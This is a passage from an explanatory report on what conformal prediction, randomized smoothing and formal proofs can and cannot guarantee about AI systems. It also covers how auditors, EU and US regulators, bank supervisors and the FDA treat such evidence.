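The obvious remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, but small groups have too few patients for this to work well. For 95% coverage, a group needs at least 19 calibration patients. With four, the best threshold is the highest of their scores, which gives 80% coverage (4/5). When the researchers calibrated separately for people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, the ranges were right at 26 of 45 visits (58%), against a target of 95%. Pooling data and setting a minimum width fixed the problem for nearly every high-risk group, but made some ranges up to 2.5 times as wide as the standard ones.

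Such gaps don't always appear. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports fairly stable coverage across age, sex and other groups in images of mouth and skin lesions. The theorem allows either outcome, so a regulator needs to ask for measurements in each group that matters.

A patient would like to know that the list is 90% reliable for someone exactly like them. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) points out that no method can guarantee this for every patient and keep the lists usefully short without further assumptions about the data. The paper's method instead pools patients for whom the model makes similar errors. This narrows the gaps in reliability between groups, but the proved guarantee still applies only to patients overall.

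### When the patients change

If the hospital opens a clinic for older people and half its patients are now 80 or older, overall coverage falls to 82.5%, the average of 95% and 70%. It falls because the new patients come from a different population than the calibration patients, even though the model and the coverage within each group haven't changed.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports an experiment on CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Coverage met its target on images that matched the calibration data. It fell short on images from a different source, and on images from the same source when the researchers changed the mix of diagnoses.

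A hospital that knows its new mix of diagnoses can reweight the calibration patients to match. Otherwise it has to recalibrate on new patients, which takes time because it must first confirm their diagnoses. Until then it has no valid guarantee, and the software's output doesn't show this.

### Randomized smoothing

Neural network verifiers can't handle the largest models, but randomized smoothing offers a statistical substitute. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large margin, a theorem shows that no small change to the original image could alter the result.

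In the usual version, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label would get a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, the result is safe against any change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Nobody can try every possible copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 99.7%. With a σ of 0.25, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1, the safe distance is then about 0.69.

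That is less than it sounds, because the distance adds up changes across the whole image. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a small color image, each number can change by about 3 steps out of 255. Szyller (2026) says in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?* that the certified distances are still tiny for anything complex and don't cover rotations or color shifts.

### What each kind of evidence adds

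Szyller ranks guarantees from "we tested it" through "holds with probability" to "provably holds", and wants machine learning to move toward proof. That makes sense for a single property, but different kinds of evidence often concern different properties. Suppose an insulin pump uses a trained model to estimate a meal's carbohydrate content from a photograph.

The proof of the dose cap rules out any dose above 10 units, whereas testing could only make such doses look rare.

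A trial without failures can support a claim about the whole product. If patients used the pump for 3,000 independent days without a dangerous low, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence that such lows occur on fewer than one day in 1,000. That claim includes lows caused by kinked tubes, bad sensor readings and patients who misjudge their meals, which the proof leaves out.

Conformal prediction can give a range that contains the true amount of carbohydrate for at least 90% of meals. A proof about the code can't establish this, because nobody can write the specification it would need. Ordinary testing can measure how often the model is wrong, but it doesn't give each meal a range the pump could use to choose a cautious dose.

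Different changes also invalidate different kinds of evidence. If the manufacturer retrains the photograph model, it needs new calibration meals and new trials, but the proof of the cap still holds. If it changes only the tubing, it has to repeat the trials but can keep the proof and the calibration. If patients start eating different food, the proof still holds because the code is the same, but the range may no longer be right for 90% of meals.

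## What auditors and conformity assessors can sign

A bank or manufacturer with a proof, test results or a statistical guarantee still needs an outsider to accept that evidence. An auditor accepts it by signing an opinion, and a conformity assessor by approving the product or issuing a certificate. Professional standards and laws limit what each can claim.

### What an audit opinion covers

The most familiar audit opinion concerns a company's accounts. Under IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting rules "in all material respects". An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, so an auditor can sign even if small errors remain. The opinion doesn't cover whether the company will survive or whether its managers run it well.

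For most other subjects, including AI systems, auditors can use *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Typically, a company makes a statement about its own system and the auditor judges whether the statement is free from material errors. The bank in the mortgage example might state that from January to June its assistant never told an applicant with a credit score below 680 that they qualified.

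The auditor can give two levels of assurance:

- For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The conclusion is positive, for example that the bank's statement is correct in all material respects.
- For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion is only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest a material error.

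Anyone who receives such a report on an AI product should check which level it gives, because limited assurance can rest on much less evidence than reasonable assurance. Neither level corresponds to a percentage. An auditor may use a sample with 95% statistical confidence as evidence, but must use professional judgment to decide whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

### Why auditors don't promise certainty

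ISA 200 states that an auditor "cannot" reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to zero. Accounts contain estimates on which reasonable people differ. Managers may withhold information or forge documents, and auditors are not trained to detect forgeries. Users also want the opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost.

ISAE 3000 is slightly more permissive, calling zero risk "very rarely attainable or cost beneficial". It says this is partly because auditors test only selected items, a company's internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive".

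A proof removes some of these obstacles for the property it covers. The auditor no longer depends on a sample, and the evidence about the model is conclusive. But somebody still has to judge whether the vendor proved the right property. A dishonest vendor could also show the auditor a proof about one program and install another.

One rule in ISA 200 favors proofs. An auditor can't skip a procedure that has no alternative merely because it is difficult or expensive. By the same reasoning, if a company states that its software fails less than once in a billion hours, an auditor can't accept a few months of testing as sufficient evidence. The auditor would need stronger evidence, such as a proof combined with other checks, or would have to decline to give an opinion.

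### A guarantee needs a suitable criterion

Before taking the job, the auditor has to decide whether there is something definite to measure the system against. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to have five characteristics:

- They are relevant to the decisions that users of the report will make.
- They are complete, so they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- They are reliable enough that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results.
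- They are neutral.
- The users can understand them.

A formal specification does well on reliability, because two sound checkers won't disagree about whether a proof is valid. Completeness is harder to achieve. "No dose exceeds 10 units" is a precise criterion for an insulin pump, but it doesn't limit how many doses the pump can give in an hour. Understandability can also be a problem, as with the 1,467 rules that AWS's software extracted from one document.

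Vague expectations don't qualify as criteria. An auditor can't give an opinion that a product is "safe" or "trustworthy" until someone defines those words.

The choice of criterion can change the result. The standard's example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. AWS's system scored well on soundness but confirmed few of the correct answers, so a report on soundness alone would make the product look far more useful than it is.

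If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a system, the auditor can report on that aspect alone, but may need to state in the report that it doesn't cover the rest. The auditor should also ask whether the company has left out a more important aspect with worse results. A pump maker that wanted an opinion on the dose cap, but not on the model that estimates carbohydrates from photographs, would have to answer that question.

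### How an auditor could test a proof

ISAE 3000 has no special procedure for formal proofs, but its general rules on evidence can be applied to them. For the bank's statement about credit scores, an auditor could work through four steps:

1. Compare the specification with the written policy, and try scores just above and below the limit. An applicant with a score of 679 would expose a rule that uses 620 instead of 680.
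2. Test the tool. The auditor can run the proof through a second checker, ask for a list of its assumptions, and submit false statements that the checker should reject.
3. Confirm that the proof matches the deployed version. A cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint for a file, shows whether the rules on the bank's server are the ones in the proof. The auditor also needs the change log, because a proof from January doesn't cover a rule that somebody edited in March.
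4. Test the parts outside the proof. The auditor can draw a random sample of conversations and compare the scores that customers gave with the scores that the software recorded. If 299 conversations contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

The first three steps could support reasonable assurance on a narrow statement, such as that the software never marked as valid an answer that approved an applicant with a recorded score below 680. The bank's broader statement about what its assistant told people also depends on the fourth step and on evidence that the bank's software blocked the answers that failed.

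Most auditors would need help from a specialist in formal methods. They have to check that the specialist is competent and objective. They also have to understand enough of the field to follow the specialist's work, and evaluate whether that work is adequate. The auditors remain solely responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) amendments on using outside experts take effect on December 15, 2026.

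Vendors that promise an error will "never" occur also make a claim about the future, but a report on a system's performance normally covers a fixed period. To keep relying on a proof, the bank would have to show in each new audit that the software and the proof's assumptions hadn't changed.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

AI vendors often offer customers a certificate or a report on their internal controls, and these examine something different from a proof.

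ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. A certifier checks, for example, whether the company assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews its own procedures. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, so a company could be certified even if its model is often wrong, provided it manages that risk properly.

PwC Canada began offering certification in February 2026. Its announcement describes the service as independent assurance in governance, risk management and compliance (PwC Canada, 2026). In Consulting.ca's *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (2026), Brenda Vethanayagam, who leads the firm's work on AI trust, says the certification gives organizations a clear, independent way to "prove their AI is trustworthy", which they had lacked. The announcement's description is more accurate, because her claim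 overstates what a management standard can do.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a company's controls over its information systems. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether the system processes data completely and accurately. Processing integrity is the closest of these to correctness, but the vendor can leave it out. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the criteria, has proposed updating them, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

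Suppose a vendor requires two people to approve every change to the mortgage rules. A SOC 2 report might confirm that two people approved every change, even if both missed that the threshold was 620. The report would still be useful alongside a proof, because good change control is evidence that the deployed rules are the proven ones. The quality of SOC reports varies, however. Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement* links to a warning from accountants that a push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity.

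*Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were developing audits specifically for AI. The following month, PwC UK (2025) launched "Assurance for AI", which gives formal independent assurance over a company's AI controls. PwC UK also tests how accurate and robust AI systems are, but lists this under its advisory services, so a customer who wants an independent opinion on a model's accuracy would need to ask whether the formal assurance covers it.

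In the United States, PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* offers an "AI Risk Report" under AICPA standards. The report covers governance, security, privacy and how companies develop and deploy their models.

### Does the EU AI Act require proofs?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act doesn't require formal safety proofs for these systems, though some websites claim it does. Providers, the companies that develop the systems or put them on the market under their own name, have to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

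Other parts of the Act are written for providers who rely on tests. Article 9 requires them to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the technical documentation must include signed and dated test reports. Probabilistic thresholds would be unnecessary if the Act required proof of zero errors.

Providers can still use proofs as evidence. Article 15 allows them to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, and a proven limit on what an AI system can do could be part of one. The article also calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to fool a model. A proof of local robustness is relevant to those measures within the region of inputs it covers.

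#### Who checks conformity

Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment procedures. Amendments that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported as in force in July 2026 changed when the high-risk rules apply, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The rules were previously due to apply from August 2026 for most stand-alone systems and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

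| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit scoring | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it fully applies harmonized standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as elevators | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 |

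In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. If a bank developed an AI system to judge customers' creditworthiness, no outside assessor would have to examine a proof about the system before the bank used it. The bank would put the proof in its technical documentation, which a regulator might later ask to see.

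A notified body, by contrast, examines the documentation itself. It can ask the provider for more evidence or tests, and run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. It could therefore ask what a proof assumes and whether the proof covers the version on sale.

#### Standards that turn the law into tests

"Appropriate" accuracy is hard to assess without more detail, which harmonized standards are supposed to supply. The European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with that standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

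The lack of finished standards was one reason for the delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards, common specifications and guidelines before the high-risk requirements applied. Until those exist, providers of biometric systems can't choose self-assessment.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard on using formal methods to assess neural networks, would give the same legal benefit only if it went through this process. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't replace the conformity assessment.

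### Annual audits in Illinois from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law, SB 315, otherwise largely follows those of California and New York.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual independent audits of developers that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a foreseeable risk that their model will materially help someone build a chemical weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from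 90 days after they first qualify if that is later.

The auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The law doesn't require an opinion on whether the model is safe. If a company's framework relies on testing, the auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it described. A formal proof would matter only if the company had made it part of its framework or offered it as evidence.

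The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that advertised a mathematical guarantee against such harm would need good grounds for it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

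### PwC's work with Amazon

An auditor's opinion is less credible if the auditor has a stake in the result. The Illinois law bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars auditor fees that depend on the result. Professional standards cover more kinds of relationships, and PwC's work with Amazon is a useful test of those standards.

PwC offers independent assurance on AI and also helps sell AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with written rules. PwC (2024) announced the partnership on the day AWS introduced the product and said it would build the checks into its own software, including a tool for medical and legal review. PwC calls itself a "launch partner", and its technology chief, Matt Wood, describes the product as "mathematically validated safeguards".

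*PwC and AWS Build Responsible AI with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock* (Likens, Gupta and colleagues) offers electric utilities faster decisions "with mathematical certainty". But AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises accuracy of "up to 99%".

PwC also uses the checks to sort companies' AI systems into the risk categories of the EU AI Act. Some of that sorting involves judgment. For example, the Act exempts certain systems from the high-risk rules if they pose no "significant risk of harm". A solver can apply this exemption only after a person or a language model has decided what is significant. Likens and colleagues say the tool supports expert judgment, which is easier to defend than a claim of certainty.

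ISAE 3000 lists five threats to an auditor's objectivity, and three could arise here:

- Self-interest is a threat because PwC earns money from products that contain the checks.
- Self-review would be a threat if PwC audited something it had helped to build. An AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE describes a financial forecasting system that PwC and AWS built for the carmaker Lucid Motors, with the checks as a "formal verification layer".
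- Advocacy is a threat because PwC has publicly promoted the product.

How the rules apply depends on who the audit client is. IESBA sets international ethics rules for accountants, and its *Technology-related Revisions* cover when a firm may provide technology services to an audit or assurance client. APESB's *Summary of proposed Technology-related Revisions to the IESBA* (2022) describes a 2022 draft that treated marketing a client's products, or developing products with the client for sale, as a close business relationship. EY, not PwC, has long audited Amazon's accounts, so the partnership doesn't create that problem for Amazon's financial audit.

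Independence would be harder to judge if a bank bought the checks directly from AWS and asked PwC for an opinion on them. PwC wouldn't be reviewing its own work, and its business relationship would be with Amazon, not the bank. But independence also depends on how the relationship looks to a reasonable and informed outsider, who might doubt that PwC would criticize a product it promotes. The bank could avoid the question by hiring a different firm.

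PwC UK says its formal assurance is "distinct from" its advisory services, but that doesn't address its partnership with AWS. PwC doesn't discuss auditor independence in its 2024 announcement or on its page about AWS products. Independence could also become an issue in Illinois if Amazon has to hire an auditor under the new law. PwC would have to decide whether the partnership counts as a "financial interest", which the law doesn't define.

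## What financial supervisors accept

Financial supervisors judge the bank rather than each of its tools, so they receive a vendor's proof as part of the bank's own evidence, normally after the bank's validators have reviewed it.

### How a US bank validates a model

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It divides validation into three parts:

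- Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design. The validator reviews its assumptions, its data and the tests that the developers ran.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's results with what actually happened. In back-testing, for example, a bank compares the defaults a model predicted with the defaults that occurred.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

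SR 26-2 doesn't mention formal proof, but a proof about a model's design would be evidence of conceptual soundness. Such a proof can't replace the other two parts, which need data about real events.

Validation also needs "effective challenge", the guidance's term for critical review by objective experts. These experts must be independent enough to criticize the model and have enough influence in the bank to get it changed. For a proof, this means someone who understands the specification should look for what it leaves out.

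The same principles apply to a product that a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps its code or data secret. The bank should still understand the product's design and the data used to develop it, and keep checking its results. Outsiders may validate the product, so the vendor could let an independent specialist check the proof against the confidential code.

The guidance says that "material model risk can remain" even after rigorous validation, and that a sound model with accurate results can still be risky if people misuse it. A vendor that claims a proof eliminates model risk is therefore promising more than supervisors expect from any validation.

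SR 26-2 isn't enforceable in itself, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. A vendor's claim that its product is "SR 26-2 compliant" would therefore have little legal meaning.

### Why a logic checker may fall outside the guidance

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It also leaves out deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use.

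A bank's mortgage assistant might combine a language model with a logic checker, as in AWS's Automated Reasoning checks. The guidance may cover neither, because the language model is generative AI and the checker applies fixed rules. Whether it covers the checker could depend on where the rules came from. If the bank chose its minimum credit score of 680 by studying past defaults, a validator could argue that the rule is based on statistical theory. The guidance covers a conventional model that calculates the credit score in either case.

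Under SR 26-2, banks should rely on their own risk management and governance practices for excluded tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that supervisors' general expectations still cover these tools. Lending and consumer protection laws also apply. But validators have no specific federal guidance on testing a language model combined with a proof engine. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves.

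The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comments on model risk, including banks' use of generative AI and agents. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

### What US supervisors have done since April

Bank examiners have already begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in June by PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

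In September, federal agencies also proposed new guidance on risks from outside suppliers, and in November they gave the public more time to respond (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The guidance could matter to any bank that buys a verification product.

The most relevant document so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners published on November 4, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

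The OCC suggests classifying a system by the harm it could do, how much it can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, so a logic checker isn't low-risk just because its rules are simple. If a bank has proved a limit on the size of each payment its agent sends, an examiner could still ask about the number of payments. The proof doesn't limit that number, just as the insulin pump's dose cap doesn't limit the number of doses.

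According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework suggests that banks document what a system may do, which data it can use and when a person must step in. A formal specification could record some of these limits, and a proof could show that the software enforces them. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Like SR 26-2, it creates no enforceable requirements.

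### Supervisors in Britain, the euro area and Singapore

None of the main documents from these three supervisors requires a formal proof, but they differ in what they cover:

- **Britain.** SS1/23, a 2023 statement from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), took effect in 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It expects independent validation, testing and regular monitoring. It also asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts to complex deterministic rules that matter to business decisions. A logic checker is therefore more likely to get a full validation under SS1/23 than under SR 26-2.
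- **The euro area.** The European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in 2025. The guide covers models that banks use to calculate capital requirements, so it wouldn't cover a mortgage chatbot. The ECB expects banks to be able to explain a machine-learning model, and to show that it performs well enough to justify its complexity. Banks also have to compare predicted and actual losses.
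- **Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025. They include generative AI and agents, so they would cover the whole mortgage assistant. MAS expects a list of the AI systems in use, an assessment of how much each one matters, and controls such as testing, fairness checks, human oversight and monitoring.

A bank could present a proof to any of the three as supporting evidence. With the ECB, for example, a proof about how a model responds to one input could help explain the model, but it wouldn't show that the model predicts losses well.

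### A credit score that never falls as income rises

Suppose a lender shows its validator a proof that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. The model uses this formula:

score = 600 + I − 300 × P/I − 40 × N

Here I is yearly income in thousands of dollars, P is yearly debt payments in thousands, and N is 1 if the applicant has been in their job for less than a year and 0 otherwise. An applicant with an income of $50,000, payments of $20,000 and at least a year in their job gets 600 + 50 − 120 = 530.

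The property to prove is that if two applications differ only in income, the one with the higher income never gets the lower score. When I rises, the second term rises. P/I falls or stays at zero, so the model subtracts less or the same amount. The total therefore can't fall. The proof assumes that income is above zero and that payments aren't negative, so the software has to reject applications that break either condition.

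For a model built from thousands of decision trees, the lender could enforce the same property during training or check it afterward with a verifier.

#### What the proof tells the validator

This proof is useful evidence of conceptual soundness. Most lenders would expect more income to make a loan safer, but a complicated model can learn the opposite from a quirk in its data, and testing might miss the problem if it affected only unusual applicants. The proof also means the lender will never have to tell a rejected applicant that she would have qualified if she had earned less.

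However, the property covers only changes in income, with everything else held fixed. If the applicant above moves to a new job that pays $60,000, her score becomes 600 + 60 − 100 − 40 = 520, ten points lower than before. The proof is still correct, because her time in the job changed too, but a lender would be wrong to tell customers that "a raise will never hurt your score."

The proof doesn't show that the weights are right, either, since a model that gave every applicant 600 points would also satisfy the property.

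#### What needs back-testing

To find out whether the model predicts defaults, the validator has to compare its predictions with what borrowers did. Suppose the lender's model puts 10,000 borrowers in a group with a 2% risk of default, which implies 200 defaults, but 350 occur. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the number by more than about 30. Either the model underestimates the risk or something, such as a recession, has hit many borrowers at once. In either case, the lender may have to recalibrate the model or limit its use, even though the proof still holds.

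Monitoring then has to continue after launch. If many applicants begin to exaggerate their incomes, the false figures will improve their results under the formula, which is consistent with the proof.

#### What needs a fair-lending analysis

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex. Suppose the lender changes the model to subtract 60 points from anyone who lives in certain mostly Black neighborhoods. Two applicants each have a long-held job, an income of $80,000 and payments of $20,000. One gets 605 points and the other, who lives in one of those neighborhoods, gets 545. The minimum is 600, so only the first gets a loan.

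Each applicant's score would rise with income, so the original proof still holds. But the proof covers only how a score changes when the same applicant has a higher income, while a fair-lending analysis compares different applicants. The validator would look for inputs that stand in for race, compare similar applicants from different groups and ask whether the lender has a legitimate reason for the difference.

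Examiners' expectations on this have changed. In 2025 the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact, meaning neutral rules that have unequal effects on protected groups. In April 2026 it also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. But deliberately using a neighborhood as a substitute for race is still illegal.

### The attempt to verify stock-trading venues

Trading rules are easier to verify than lending decisions because the operator of a trading venue writes the rules itself. Aesthetic Integration, a London start-up later renamed Imandra after its product, tried to persuade financial regulators to check trading rules with formal verification.

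Its main example was a dark pool, a private venue where investors can trade shares without showing their orders to the public. In January 2015 the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay about $14 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case over its US dark pool. The SEC objected to orders priced in fractions of a cent, which let some traders get ahead of others. It also objected to an undisclosed feature that stopped certain orders from trading with each other.

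The start-up's founders, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, turned UBS's public description of the pool into a formal model of about 800 lines. They then asked Imandra whether the rules for ranking orders were consistent. Within two seconds it found that they weren't, and it later produced an example with three orders at the same price:

- Order 1 goes ahead of order 2, because they arrived together and order 2 is conditional, meaning that the trader still has to confirm it.
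- Order 2 goes ahead of order 3, because both are conditional and order 2 is larger.
- Order 3 goes ahead of order 1, because it arrived earlier.

No queue can satisfy all three rules. A person reading the document could easily miss this, because each rule makes sense by itself.

The result applied to UBS's public description of the pool, not to the pool itself. Ignatovich and Passmore had no access to UBS's software and didn't consult the bank, and they acknowledged that the ambiguous text might mean something else. If the software used a different ranking, as it probably had to, the public description was wrong, which would be a different but also serious problem.

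Another of their checks failed for a harmless reason. They tried to use Imandra to prove that an order with an equal or better price always trades first, other things being equal. Imandra found a counterexample, caused by an optional setting that clients could choose. The specification was too simple, and someone who understood the venue had to recognize that.

For the undisclosed feature, Ignatovich and Passmore proposed proving that only the restrictions in UBS's public document can stop two matching orders from trading. This is a good property to prove about the real software, but a model built from the public document contains only the disclosed restrictions, so a secret one would not appear in it. Catching the secret restriction would require comparing the model with the live system, which they also proposed doing, by generating tests from the model and replaying past trades through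 it.

UBS seems to have liked the idea, since the start-up won first place among 620 companies in the bank's innovation contest that year.

#### Plain English or a program

In March 2016 the start-up made its case to another US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which was considering new rules for automated trading. The CFTC had suggested that exchanges describe their systems in plain English. Aesthetic Integration (2016) replied that nobody can check such a description automatically against the software, and that a small change to the code can make it false without anyone noticing.

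It proposed that exchanges publish an executable program with a precise mathematical meaning. The program should contain everything needed to simulate the exchange, and it should reproduce the exchange's real trading records. Reproducing those records would connect the specification with the actual system. The CFTC abandoned its proposed rules in 2020.

Meanwhile, the SEC was rewriting its disclosure rules for dark pools and similar venues. Its *Comments on Proposed Rule* lists a meeting between SEC staff and Aesthetic Integration on May 8, 2018. That July, the SEC adopted a new form, described in *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2018). Operators must disclose how their venues work and what their affiliates do there, and much of this information becomes public. But operators provide written answers, and the SEC didn't require an executable specification.

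The SEC's review of those answers is also narrower than the one the start-up wanted. In Markets Media's *Dark-Pool Operators in Spotlight* (2018), Brett Redfearn, who ran the SEC's trading division, said the review was mainly meant to judge "whether the disclosures are sufficient", although the SEC could act if the disclosures revealed a violation. The investor group Healthy Markets Association (2016) had described the proposed legal check as a "red flag" review that looks for obvious violations. A reviewer could spot a rule that openly allows prices in fractions of a cent, but might not notice that three reasonable ranking rules form a loop.

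The start-up also claimed that its method could cut an investigation like one in Hong Kong from years to a couple of days, according to Markets Media's *Financial Industry Looks to Automated Reasoning*. The regulator there had fined the French bank BNP Paribas HK$15 million, alleging that for almost a year and a half its dark pool hadn't given priority to the best prices, even though the bank had told clients it would. A formal model of the promised rules could quickly identify trades that broke them. Investigators would still need complete trading records and would have to find out why the software behaved differently and who knew.

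## What medical regulators accept

Unlike a bank supervisor, a medical regulator rules on each product, so it wants evidence about patients as well as about software.

### The US test for a medical device

Before a device goes on sale, the FDA looks for "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. Section 860.7 in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines the two words separately:

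- A device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence also has to show that it poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury.
- A device is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for.

Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a level of confidence, whereas the FDA defines safety by weighing a device's benefits against its risks. An insulin pump that occasionally causes low glucose can meet that definition if it prevents enough harm. The section containing the definition dates from 1978 and is still in the eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2026).

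A manufacturer can submit any evidence it likes, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". The rule counts five kinds:

- well-controlled investigations, which compare the device with a placebo, another treatment, no treatment or past patients
- partially controlled studies
- studies and objective trials without matched controls
- well-documented case histories by qualified experts
- reports of significant human experience with a device already on the market

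The FDA does not accept isolated case reports, unsubstantiated opinions or reports with too little detail for scientific evaluation as evidence. If Pramaana told the FDA that it has never produced a "confidently wrong verified answer" without saying how many answers it had produced, the agency could disregard the statement for lack of detail.

#### Where a proof fits

Mathematical proof isn't on the FDA's list of accepted evidence. However, the FDA also considers a device's reliability, and the evidence it may require for safety includes nonclinical investigations, such as laboratory studies. A proof that an insulin pump never gives more than 10 units at once would fit best among the nonclinical investigations.

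A proof can cover faults that a clinical study would probably miss. If 300 patients use the pump for 90 days, the study covers 27,000 patient-days. A software fault that appears once in a million patient-days has less than a 3% chance of occurring during the study.

Effectiveness is harder to prove. A pump that never delivered insulin would satisfy the dose limit but wouldn't treat the patient. Under the rule, evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations. The U.S. Code lets the FDA accept other valid evidence if qualified experts can responsibly conclude from it that the device will have its claimed effect. For a pump, that conclusion depends on how patients' glucose responds, so a proof about the pump's software is not enough.

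### Three routes to the US market

- In the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.
- The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but don't need the strictest controls. The manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness independently.
- Premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk devices, in class III, and requires clinical evidence.

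FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that a new device goes into class III if it isn't equivalent to a predicate. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to find one. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reports that the FDA had authorized 950 AI devices by June 2024: 924 through the 510(k) route, 22 through De Novo and four through PMA.

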